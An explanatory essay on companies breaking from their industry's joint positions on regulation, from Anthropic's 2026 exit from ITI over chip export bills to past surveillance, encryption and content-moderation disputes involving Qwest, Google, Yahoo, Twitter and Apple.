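# When Frontier AI Labs Break Ranks With Their Industry on Regulation

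## What is an industry joint position, and what counts as breaking from it?

Technology companies deal with governments largely as a group. They fund trade associations to lobby for them, and they write open letters, make pledges and settle disputes on common terms together. Firms have a joint position when several of them take the same stance on a law, rule or government demand through one of these channels. A company breaks ranks when it publicly opposes, or acts against, its industry's joint position. Companies have done this over surveillance, encryption and the moderation of online content. More recently, frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have done it over AI law.

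For example, Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, broke with its industry in September 2026 by resigning from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large Washington trade association. It resigned because ITI wanted Congress to strip three export-control bills from the annual defence bill. Curi (2026) reported the exit in the Axios article *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*.

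### Anthropic's exit from ITI

The bills concern the chips that run AI models. In 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). President Trump eased the policy in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. A month later, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Neither administration needed a vote in Congress to make these changes, and a later one could reverse them the same way. The three bills would put tighter limits into statute.

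The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say in chip export decisions now made by the Commerce Department. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, wants Congress to review chip exports as it reviews foreign military sales. As Curi described the bill in September, the department would have to notify Congress and wait through a review period before licensing sensitive chips for an adversary country. As of December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese firms that use such chips remotely, in data centres outside China.

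The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling. Under the bill, the department would have to set rules for keeping track of advanced chips after export, through either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. It would push allied governments to restrict sales of these machines to China, chiefly those made by ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and would give the allies 150 days to align their controls. Negotiators softened one provision so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so.

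The bills had wide support in committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs all three bills. The committee also advanced MATCH. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that in July all three were set to be included in the manager's amendment to the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it is much more likely to pass than one that needs its own floor vote. The White House's position was less clear. Curi reported that the White House had given technical assistance with the package, while Semafor reported in August that it opposed the bills.

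ITI wrote to the Armed Services Committees of both chambers on 3 September and urged them to take the bills out, arguing that they would hurt American dominance in world markets. It called an 18-month review period "an eternity". ITI had argued similarly in a September 2025 letter against another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, which it called "overly broad" and warned would complicate export licensing and strain the bureau that handles it (ITI, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes the market argument more pointedly, saying that restrictions could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market, as summarised in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

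Anthropic supports all three bills. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. In July the company publicly called for tighter controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Much of the disagreement is about whether a shortage of American chips slows Chinese AI labs more than a captive home market speeds up Chinese chipmakers. The evidence so far does not settle this.

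An ITI spokesperson said that Anthropic had left over "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership", and that the members were "aligned" in thinking the bills would undermine American technology. The full House later passed its defence bill, but by mid-October the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On 3 December Nvidia's Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, and on the same day its chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. The final text of the defence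 bill had not appeared by 4 December, so the three measures were close to passing but not yet law.

### How members arrive at a common line

Companies fund a trade association through annual dues. These usually rise with a member's revenue, so the largest firms supply much of the budget, and they also tend to hold the board seats. Under American tax law, a company cannot deduct the share of its dues that pays for lobbying, and the association must either tell members what that share is or pay a tax on it. ITI represents 80 companies, according to senior vice president Mike Flynn's June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). Its members include Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple.

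A typical position starts as a draft by the association's staff. Policy staff from the member companies comment on it, and the drafters cut or make vague whatever a member finds intolerable. Often there is no formal vote. A member that dislikes the result can withhold effort, complain to the board or leave, and the threat to leave carries more weight when the member's dues are large. Joint positions therefore tend towards what the least willing member will accept. If one member would accept outside audits of its products, a second would accept a duty to report accidents and a third would accept no new duty at all, the only text that all three could sign would contain no binding duties.

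Firms also find it easier to agree on opposing a bill than on supporting one, because supporters must agree on its wording, while opponents may each dislike a different clause. A chipmaker that objects to lost sales and a cloud company that objects to tracking requirements can sign the same letter.

Nvidia looks like the least willing member in the ITI case. A former congressional staff member who dealt with the company for several months named it as the biggest opponent of AI OVERWATCH and the Chip Security Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). A lab that buys chips has less reason to object and might even gain, because chips that Nvidia cannot ship to China remain available to American buyers. But ITI did not say how many members were for and against, and other members may have had their own reasons, so Nvidia's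 influence over the letter is an inference. ITI sent the letter even though Anthropic objected, so not every member had a veto. "Broad consensus" evidently meant that enough members agreed, or that the members who mattered most to the association did.

### Why firms pool their lobbying

The standard account of why firms combine comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson observed that the defeat of an unwelcome rule is a collective good, because every firm in the industry benefits whether or not it helped pay for the campaign. Each firm therefore has a reason to let the others pay, so a shared interest is not enough to make firms act together.

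In a simplified form of Olson's model, let V be what the whole industry gains from defeating a rule, F be one firm's fraction of that gain, and C be the cost of the campaign. The firm will pay for the campaign by itself if F × V is greater than C. For example, if V is $2 billion and C is $10 million, a firm with 40% of the gain would save $800 million, so it would pay. Forty firms with 0.25% each would save $5 million apiece, so none would pay alone, although together they would save $200 million, twenty times the cost. Olson concluded that small groups, and groups in which one member has a very large stake, organise far more readily than large, evenly divided ones. The member with the large stake then carries a disproportionate share of the burden. This fits Nvidia, which did not leave chip policy to ITI. Banks, the Republican senator who sponsors AI OVERWATCH, told Huang at the December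 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against his earlier bill.

Larger groups need what Olson called selective incentives, benefits that only members receive. A trade association's include early information about legislation, access to officials and help when a member is in trouble. ITI gave Anthropic such help in March 2026, when it joined a court brief in the lab's lawsuit against the Pentagon (TechNet, 2026). Anthropic gave up its claim to these services when it resigned, but it will still benefit from the collective goods that ITI wins for AI companies in general.

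Olson's theory predicts quiet free riding. A firm that finds a campaign not worth its money can stay in the association, say nothing and let the others work. Breaking ranks in public is harder, because it annoys peers and sometimes investors. The theory therefore explains well why associations exist and why big members lead them, but it does not by itself explain public dissent. A dissenter may expect to lose if the association succeeds, it may want a reputation with legislators or customers, or its managers may believe that the common position is wrong.

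### The forms of a position and of a break

How firmly a joint position binds a company depends on its form. An association letter commits every member in the eyes of the recipient, even members that had little to do with it, so silence counts as assent. An open letter commits only the companies that sign, but a missing name is easy to notice. In a common settlement, several firms end a dispute with a government on the same terms, and a firm that stays out keeps its legal claims. A shared pledge, unlike the other forms, concerns the firms' own conduct. In July 2023, for example, seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House, which were public promises that no law compels them to keep.

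The ways a company can break from any of these differ in how much it stands to lose. It risks least when it publicly endorses a measure that its peers oppose, as Anthropic has done in splitting from OpenAI and Google over state AI safety legislation, or when it declines to sign. Curi noted that Anthropic was the only major company that did not directly sign a July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A company that resigns loses more, since it gives up services and allies. Suing a government costs money and damages goodwill, and refusing a government demand can bring penalties or the loss of contracts. A break that risks more is better evidence of conviction, though a firm may also accept large losses for commercial gain. Refusals of government demands are also hard to classify. They count as breaks where the firm's peers have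 accepted the same terms, but peers who each accept separately form a looser common front than peers who sign one letter.

A break can also be on the stricter or the looser side. In a stricter-side break, the dissenter accepts or asks for more protection of the public than its peers do. In a looser-side break, it rejects a restraint that they accept, as Meta did in July 2025 when it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. "Strict" refers to protection, not obedience, so a company that refuses to hand its users' messages to the police may be on the stricter side because it is protecting their privacy. The label doesn't depend on whether the dissenter is right or who would bear the burden. Anthropic's exit from ITI was a stricter-side break, but the export bills would restrain Nvidia and ASML far more than Anthropic.

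### What does not count

A company that never joined its industry's position cannot break from it, though its support may still be useful to a bill's sponsors. In June 2026, six companies that specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter supporting the Chip Security Act (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). These firms could plausibly profit from selling what the bill would require. Signing was a break only for those that had previously joined the industry's opposition.

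Moving first can also be mistaken for breaking ranks. Anthropic published a safety framework, an account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The industry had no agreed position against publishing such documents, so Anthropic was only early, and its rivals' quick imitation suggests they had no deep objection. If the industry had held a common position and one firm's defection had ended it, that would have been a real and successful break.

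The hardest case to classify is a firm that supports a measure its association opposes. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would support efforts by Congress to limit chip transfers, according to Al Jazeera's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Less than three months earlier, ITI, with Nvidia among its members, had asked Congress to drop all three chip bills. A firm in this position may have lost an argument inside the association, may have changed its mind, or may be taking credit for a reasonable public stance while its dues fund the opposition. Outsiders can rarely tell which. Banks was openly sceptical of Huang's change of position. Such a firm breaks ranks only when it contradicts the association on the particular measure or stops paying its dues.

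### Three questions for each case

A break can be sincere and useless, or self-interested and good for the public. Three questions keep these matters apart, and they apply to every case that follows:

1. What did the firm stand to gain or lose?
2. What happened to the rule?
3. What happened to the protection that the rule's supporters wanted?

Anthropic stood to gain from the chip bills, which would hold back Chinese competitors and might ease its own access to scarce chips. This may be an example of what economists call raising rivals' costs, where a firm profits from a rule because the rule burdens its competitors more. But Anthropic was also opposing two of its major investors, Nvidia and Amazon, which are both ITI members, as Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) noted. Amodei's stated view of the danger and the company's commercial interest are both reasons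 to support the bills, so we can't tell from the exit alone which of them motivated the company.

The bills advanced, but Anthropic's departure probably had little to do with it. They had passed committee almost without opposition and were already in the Senate package when Anthropic resigned. After that, the Nvidia scandal helped them most. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters in November that it had made passage more likely. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supported the bills, said the remaining obstacle was the White House, and that siding with Nvidia would now hurt it. At most, Anthropic's exit made it harder for ITI to present the industry as united.

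Passing a statute doesn't guarantee that it will keep chips from China's military and AI labs. Until the Justice Department brought smuggling indictments in 2025, Huang and Nvidia had argued that there was no such smuggling. At the December hearing, Huang conceded, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Chips are therefore getting past existing controls. Location tracking might stop some of the smuggling, depending on how well the Commerce Department enforces it. If Huang is right about Huawei, tighter limits could over time make China less dependent on American chips.

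## What happened when one company stood alone on surveillance or encryption?

Disputes over surveillance and encryption are older than disputes over AI law, and most have ended. The companies involved, like Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon over domestic surveillance, were mostly responding to a government demand rather than rejecting a text their peers had signed. Governments usually make these demands of each company separately, and often in secret.

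### Qwest and the call records

In May 2006, USA Today reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. Call records show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Qwest, the local telephone company in much of the western United States, had reportedly refused to provide its records. EFF, a digital rights group, quoted the newspaper's sources as saying that Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, was "deeply troubled" by the NSA's assertion that Qwest did not need a court order. Nacchio's lawyer said in a statement carried by the Associated Press (2006) that the request came in autumn 2001. Nacchio had concluded that handing over the records of Qwest's 15 million customers without legal process would violate the Telecommunications Act. CBS News wrote that he "broke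 ranks with fellow former Bell companies".

The fullest official account is a 2009 working draft by the NSA's inspector general, which the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. It covers the surveillance programme that President Bush authorised on 4 October 2001 and identifies the companies only by letters. NSA staff told them taking part was voluntary. Companies A, B and C agreed within days, each "officially unaware" that the others had agreed. Whichever company refused was therefore not breaking from a joint position, and may not have known it was alone.

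Refusal was also more common than the press believed. Company F, an internet provider, stayed out because it feared lawsuits. The NSA gave up on Company G after the company's general counsel asked for outside legal advice. Company E's chief executive agreed in February 2002 to supply call records. Talks continued into 2003, and the company's general counsel later decided against it. Company E may be Qwest, though this is a guess based on geography. The NSA wanted Company E's records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, which was in Qwest's territory. If so, the general counsel deserves the credit for refusing, since Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive, had agreed and then left the company in 2002.

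According to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*, Nacchio also claimed in court papers that the government denied Qwest contracts because he had turned the NSA down on 27 February 2001, months before the September attacks. He was fighting an insider-trading conviction, and showing that he had expected those contracts helped his case. *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (Henson, 2007) reported that documents unsealed in October 2007 contradicted him. The evidence that Qwest suffered for its refusal is therefore weak.

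If the press account is right, Qwest kept its customers' records from the NSA for several years, except for calls that another carrier handled. No other company publicly followed. The programme changed because companies that had complied became worried. After the New York Times exposed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, one of them told the NSA that it would rather act under a court order. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court signed one on 24 May 2006 that gave the NSA essentially the same bulk access as before, so most telephone users gained no privacy. In 2008 Congress granted immunity from lawsuits to the companies that had helped.

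### Google and the search subpoena

In 2005 the Justice Department was defending the Child Online Protection Act, a 1998 law against commercial websites that exposed minors to sexual material. The Supreme Court had sent the case back for trial, partly to find out whether filtering software could protect children while restricting speech less. For a planned study of filters, the department subpoenaed Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL for every web address in their indexes and the text of every search users had entered in June and July 2005. The other three companies supplied data, but Google objected.

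The department reduced its demand as Google resisted, first to one million addresses and a week of searches, and then to 50,000 addresses and 5,000 searches. Judge James Ware of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Google to hand over the addresses but not the searches in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Compel* (2006).

Google's arguments were mostly commercial. It said the data were irrelevant to the case, extracting them would take up to eight days of engineering time, and releasing them would expose trade secrets and lose users' trust. Ware pointed out that Google promised in its privacy policy to protect only "personal information", which did not clearly include search text. But he thought some users still expected privacy, and that losing their goodwill would do Google real harm. Since both samples would serve the same purpose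 in the study, he ruled that the second did not justify that harm. He raised users' privacy on his own initiative, noting that people type their names and credit card numbers into search engines. He did not base the decision on a right to privacy, so it gave the next company little to rely on.

Wong (2006), a Google lawyer, called the ruling "a clear victory for our users". That was fair for Google's users, but the ruling did nothing for people who searched with Yahoo, Microsoft or AOL, which had already complied. Those people were at risk because search text can identify a person even without a name attached. In August 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches for researchers, with numbers in place of user names, and New York Times reporters soon traced one of the numbers to a woman in Georgia.

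Google's refusal probably did little harm to children. The government told the court that it already had enough data for its study and that Google's data would add "substantial luster". A federal court struck down the law the study was meant to defend in 2007, and the law never took effect.

### Yahoo's secret challenge

Yahoo had complied with the 2005 search subpoena, but it fought a much more serious demand two years later. The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the government direct companies to help it monitor people it reasonably believed were abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused to comply with the directives it received, arguing that they violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches because they would also collect Americans' messages.

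The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. When Yahoo appealed and still refused to comply, the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The fine would have totaled about $26 million after four weeks and more than $446 million after eight. Yahoo started complying in May while its appeal continued.

Yahoo lost the appeal in August 2008. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review accepted that a company may argue for its users' constitutional rights. But it held that foreign intelligence surveillance aimed at people believed to be abroad does not need a warrant, and that the government's safeguards made the searches reasonable. The court published a censored opinion in 2009 without Yahoo's name. In 2013 the public learned that Yahoo had brought the case, and in September 2014 the government released about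 1,500 pages of the file, including the request for the fine.

Of these early cases, Yahoo's is the best evidence that a company acted out of conviction. Yahoo couldn't advertise its resistance to customers, and the Act already protected companies from lawsuits if they obeyed, so obeying would have been cheaper and safer. Secrecy also kept rivals from supporting it. According to an NSA slide that Snowden leaked, Microsoft began participating in the resulting programme, PRISM, in September 2007, Google in January 2009 and Facebook in June 2009.

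Users were in a slightly worse legal position after the case. Congress had replaced the Act in July 2008 with a similar but longer-lasting statute, and Yahoo's defeat set a precedent in the government's favour. The only lasting gain was the ruling that a company can assert its users' rights in court.

### The 2014 settlement and Twitter's lawsuit

After Snowden's leaks, the large internet companies wanted to show customers how few accounts the government had asked about, but the law stopped them from publishing the numbers. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn took the matter to the surveillance court and settled with the Justice Department in January 2014. Apple, which was not a party, used the settlement's terms the same day.

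The settlement gave companies two ways to report national security requests. They could report each kind separately, such as surveillance court orders and national security letters (demands for records that the FBI issues without a judge), in bands of 1,000. Or they could report a single total in bands of 250, so a company with no requests and one with 200 would both report "0–249". Companies also had to wait six months before reporting surveillance court orders, or two years if an order was the first for a new product or service.

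Twitter had not joined the case and did not accept the terms. It drafted a report with more detailed figures, but the FBI told it that parts of the draft were classified, and in October 2014 Twitter sued. It argued that the First Amendment allowed it to publish the number of requests it had received, and to say if it had received none of a certain kind. This was a clean break on the stricter side, because its peers had signed a common text and Twitter wanted more disclosure than that text allowed. Twitter's stake was partly commercial. It ran a mostly public service and probably received few requests, so reporting in a wide band made it look more involved in surveillance than it was.

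In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which put reporting bands into statute and narrowed some of them. A company that publishes one combined total a year may now use bands of 100. The Act also ended the bulk collection of call records that Qwest had reportedly refused to support. Twitter's lawsuit was at most a minor cause of the Act. Snowden's disclosures had turned opinion against the programme, and a federal appeals court had ruled it unlawful in May.

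Twitter lost its lawsuit. A district judge ruled for the government in 2020 after reading a classified declaration about the harm that disclosure could do. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the decision in March 2023. It agreed that the restriction had to pass the most demanding constitutional test, but held that it passed because adversaries could use exact figures to learn which services the government was watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, more than nine years after Twitter sued. None of the five settling companies had joined as a plaintiff. Congress gave users somewhat narrower reporting bands, but the lawsuit won them no further detail.

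### Apple against the FBI

Apple had more success in 2016, although it never won a final ruling. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered the husband's locked work iPhone. On 16 February a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock it under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders.

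The FBI wanted to guess the passcode, but the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses, imposed growing delays between guesses, and accepted them only by hand. The order required Apple to write a version of its operating system without these obstacles. The FBI couldn't use its own version because an iPhone runs only system software that carries Apple's cryptographic signature. Each guess would still take about 80 milliseconds, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

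Apple had helped investigators extract data from older iPhones at least 70 times, by federal prosecutors' count. This time it refused to build a tool to help unlock the phone, arguing that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company do so. It also warned that other police forces and foreign governments would demand the same tool once it existed. The FBI replied that it had a warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, the county government, and that it was asking for help with one phone in a terrorism case.

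Apple's rivals were cautious at first, but by early March Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and others had signed a joint brief supporting Apple, and Twitter, eBay and LinkedIn had signed another. They joined because a court that could use a general statute to make Apple weaken its product could do the same to any of them. In a little over two weeks, Apple's lone refusal had become close to an industry position.

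The day before the main hearing, the FBI said that an outside party had offered a way into the phone. The bureau unlocked the phone and dropped the case on 28 March. The San Bernardino dispute set no precedent, although a New York magistrate had ruled for Apple in a separate drug case that February. In 2018, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's technical staff had not pursued every possible source of help before the bureau went to court.

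iPhone users avoided an Apple-made tool for defeating the passcode. They were still exposed to the flaw that the FBI had bought access to, and the FBI did not tell Apple what it was. Investigators got the phone's contents a few weeks late, so in this instance Apple's refusal cost them little. It might have cost them a great deal if no outside party had known a way in.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

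In August 2021 Apple broke with the industry again, in a direction that surprised the people who had defended it in 2016. Google, Microsoft and Facebook already checked photos for known images of child sexual abuse, but they did so on their own servers, after the user had uploaded them. Apple proposed to do part of the checking on the user's phone. It planned to start in the United States, for people who stored their photos in iCloud, its online storage service. The system would have worked as follows:

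1. Child-protection organisations, including the American clearinghouse NCMEC, would give Apple digital fingerprints of abuse images that they had already confirmed. Apple would keep only fingerprints that organisations under at least two different governments had both supplied.
2. Apple would encrypt this list with a key of its own and place it on every phone, where the owner could not read it.
3. When a user uploaded a photo, the phone would compute the photo's fingerprint with NeuralHash, a neural network that gives nearly identical pictures the same fingerprint even after cropping or a change of colour.
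4. The phone would combine this fingerprint with the encrypted list through private set intersection, a method for finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the others. It would not learn whether the photo matched. It would upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which included a small copy of the picture.
5. Apple's servers could open the outer layer of a voucher only if the photo matched. They could open the inner layer only once an account had about 30 matches.
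6. Apple would then run a second fingerprint check and have an employee look at the small copies. If the employee confirmed abuse images, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

The threshold in the fifth step relied on secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and t points determine a curve whose equation has degree t − 1. The phone would hide the inner key in a curve of degree 29, and each matching voucher would give Apple one point on it. With 30 points Apple could work out the curve and so the key, but with only 29, every possible key would remain equally likely.

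Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging an account was below one in a trillion per year. In its tests, NeuralHash wrongly matched 3 out of about 100 million ordinary photos, but Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of 100,000 photos would produce 0.1 false matches on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 false matches in one library would be far smaller than one in a trillion. This calculation covers only accidental matches. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhones and made harmless images whose fingerprints matched. Apple answered that the final version would differ and that the second check would catch forgeries.

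Cryptographers worried more about who would choose the list. The encryption that hid the abuse images from phone owners would also hide any other picture a government managed to add, such as a political cartoon. Apple promised to refuse such requests and pointed to its rule about two governments. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, including several inventors of modern cryptography, replied in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (October 2021) that a company's policy can't reliably withstand a law. Two Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, warned that it could easily be used for surveillance and censorship. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, called Apple's plan the wrong approach and said WhatsApp would not adopt it. Apple's position was awkward because it had told a court in 2016 that no one could confine a dangerous tool to its first use.

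The child-protection case was also serious. In 2020 Apple sent 265 reports of suspected abuse material to NCMEC, while Facebook sent more than 20 million. Differences between the companies' customers and services are unlikely to explain the whole gap, so Apple was probably missing a great deal. Every copy that circulates further harms the child in it, and a report sometimes leads the police to a person who is abusing children now. NCMEC welcomed the plan. Its defenders also argued that scanning on the phone could reveal less than scanning on a server, because Apple would learn nothing about an account below the threshold. But the system could not have found new images, and an offender could have avoided it by turning iCloud Photos off.

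Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It explained in 2023 that scanning private storage would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for broader surveillance. No large rival had copied the design.

The withdrawal protected privacy, because hundreds of millions of phones do not carry a hidden list that a government could try to extend, but it left a gap in child safety that Apple has not closed. Apple sent NCMEC 267 reports in 2023, while Google sent about 1.5 million. The British charity NSPCC counted 337 recorded abuse-image offences involving Apple services in England and Wales alone in the year to March 2023. Report counts are crude because many reports are duplicates or give the police too little to act on, but they are consistent with abuse images on Apple's services going largely undetected. In December 2024, a woman whose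 childhood abuse appears in such images sued Apple for abandoning the plan, on behalf of a possible group of 2,680 victims.

Apple's original break is also hard to classify as "stricter" or "looser," because its plan offered more protection to abused children but less to everyone's private files.

### The British order to Apple

On the day it dropped the scanning plan, Apple announced Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of iCloud. Apple normally holds the keys to a user's backups and photos, so it can open them when it receives a warrant. With ADP on, only the user's devices hold those keys. Apple still holds the keys to mail, contacts and calendars, as the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains.

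In January 2025 Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, which under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a company to keep the ability to help with investigations. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February. Court documents later showed that it covered customers worldwide and required Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable", according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

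Apple stopped offering ADP in Britain and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. Sources disagree on whether this was defiance. Computer Weekly wrote that Apple withdrew ADP rather than comply. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) describes Apple as having in effect complied, since it can now open the accounts of British users who would otherwise have turned ADP on. Both descriptions are partly right, because Apple gave the government much of what it wanted inside Britain but built no way into the encrypted accounts of people elsewhere.

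Apple had public support from at least one rival, WhatsApp. Cathcart, who had attacked the scanning plan, told the BBC in June 2025 that the case could set "a dangerous precedent". He submitted evidence to the tribunal, but it refused to let WhatsApp intervene in the related case brought by campaign groups, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* (2025). The law forbids companies to reveal these notices, and Apple's is known only through a leak, so no one outside government can say whether other companies have received similar notices and obeyed or resisted them.

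The American government probably did more than any company to narrow the order. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said it could harm Americans' privacy, and President Trump compared it to something you hear about with China. The Home Office reportedly replaced the order in autumn 2025 with a notice limited to British users, and in October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim with both sides' agreement. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Apple had returned to the tribunal that year to fight the new notice.

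In *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026 that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would damage national security. The tribunal found that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). It kept the notice's contents secret for now and did not decide whether the notice is lawful.

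Little has changed for users since February 2025. People in Britain still can't turn ADP on. Those who already had it will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline as of 19 November. Liberty (2026), one of the campaign groups in the case, cites an estimate of 39 to 40 million iCloud users in Britain. Far fewer would have lost anything directly, because ADP is optional. Neither side has published how many people used it.

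Privacy and child safety conflict here too, but the notice concerns access to particular accounts under a warrant rather than scanning of everyone's photos. British users' data is less secure, because a thief who broke into Apple's systems, or an official who abused the power, could reach backups that ADP would have kept closed. The government says users are safer because police can read the stored files of suspected terrorists and child abusers. A spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped in this way for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The government has not published figures on how many investigations ADP has blocked. Offenders could also move to another encrypted service, though technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch.

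The tribunal expects to hear the main case in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the judges can decide two of them entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on the second, it could offer ADP in Britain again. If it loses, the Home Office could seek similar notices against other companies whose users hold their own encryption keys.

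## Did companies that broke ranks on content moderation make users safer?

Governments made most surveillance demands one company at a time. Companies have mostly split over content moderation (deciding which posts a service removes, labels or promotes) in legislatures, where they lobby openly and through trade associations. This makes it easier to see when a company breaks ranks. Judging whether the break made users safer is no easier, though, because a rule that prevents one harm online can cause another.

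### The fight over FOSTA-SESTA

American law on content moderation starts from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which courts do not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. If a customer posts a defamatory review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but not the site. Section 230 also protects sites that remove material in good faith, but it has never protected anyone from federal criminal charges.

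This immunity extended even to Backpage, a classified advertising site. Three women sued the site, saying traffickers had sold them there as minors, and in 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed their case under Section 230. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove words suggesting the person for sale was a child. In August 2017 Senators Rob Portman and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), which would let victims sue and states prosecute websites that assisted trafficking. Congress later combined it with a House bill called FOSTA.

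The largest internet companies, including Google, Facebook, Amazon and Twitter, opposed SESTA through the Internet Association. In September its general counsel, Abigail Slater, told a Senate committee that the bill could lead to less monitoring of trafficking, according to Next TV's *Computer Cos. to Hill*. If a site is liable only for what it knows, searching for trafficking creates a risk, because moderators will find some cases and miss others, and a plaintiff can use the records of the search. The site can lower that risk by not looking, or by deleting whole categories of posts. The companies also warned that smaller sites without big legal teams would face overwhelming liability, according to a news report that Consumer Watchdog reposted.

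Reuters' *Oracle Breaks With Tech Industry on Online Human Trafficking Bill* (2017) reported that Oracle endorsed SESTA on 6 September and that its senior vice president, Kenneth Glueck, wrote to the sponsors that the bill would not end the internet. Oracle was the first large technology company to dissent. IBM, Hewlett Packard and Disney also backed the bill before the big platforms did, according to the advocacy group C-Fam. These firms mainly sold software, hardware and films, so they had little use for Section 230. Oracle was also suing Google over its use of Java code in Android. The sponsors gained some business allies, but the companies gave up almost nothing by supporting the bill.

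On 3 November, after senators revised the bill, the Internet Association dropped its opposition and endorsed it. The original text covered "knowing conduct" that assisted trafficking, so a site might have been liable for deliberately running a chat feature even if it didn't know traffickers were using it. MediaPost's *Internet Association Changes Course, Endorses Anti-Backpage Bill* explained that the new text covered only "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" the crime.

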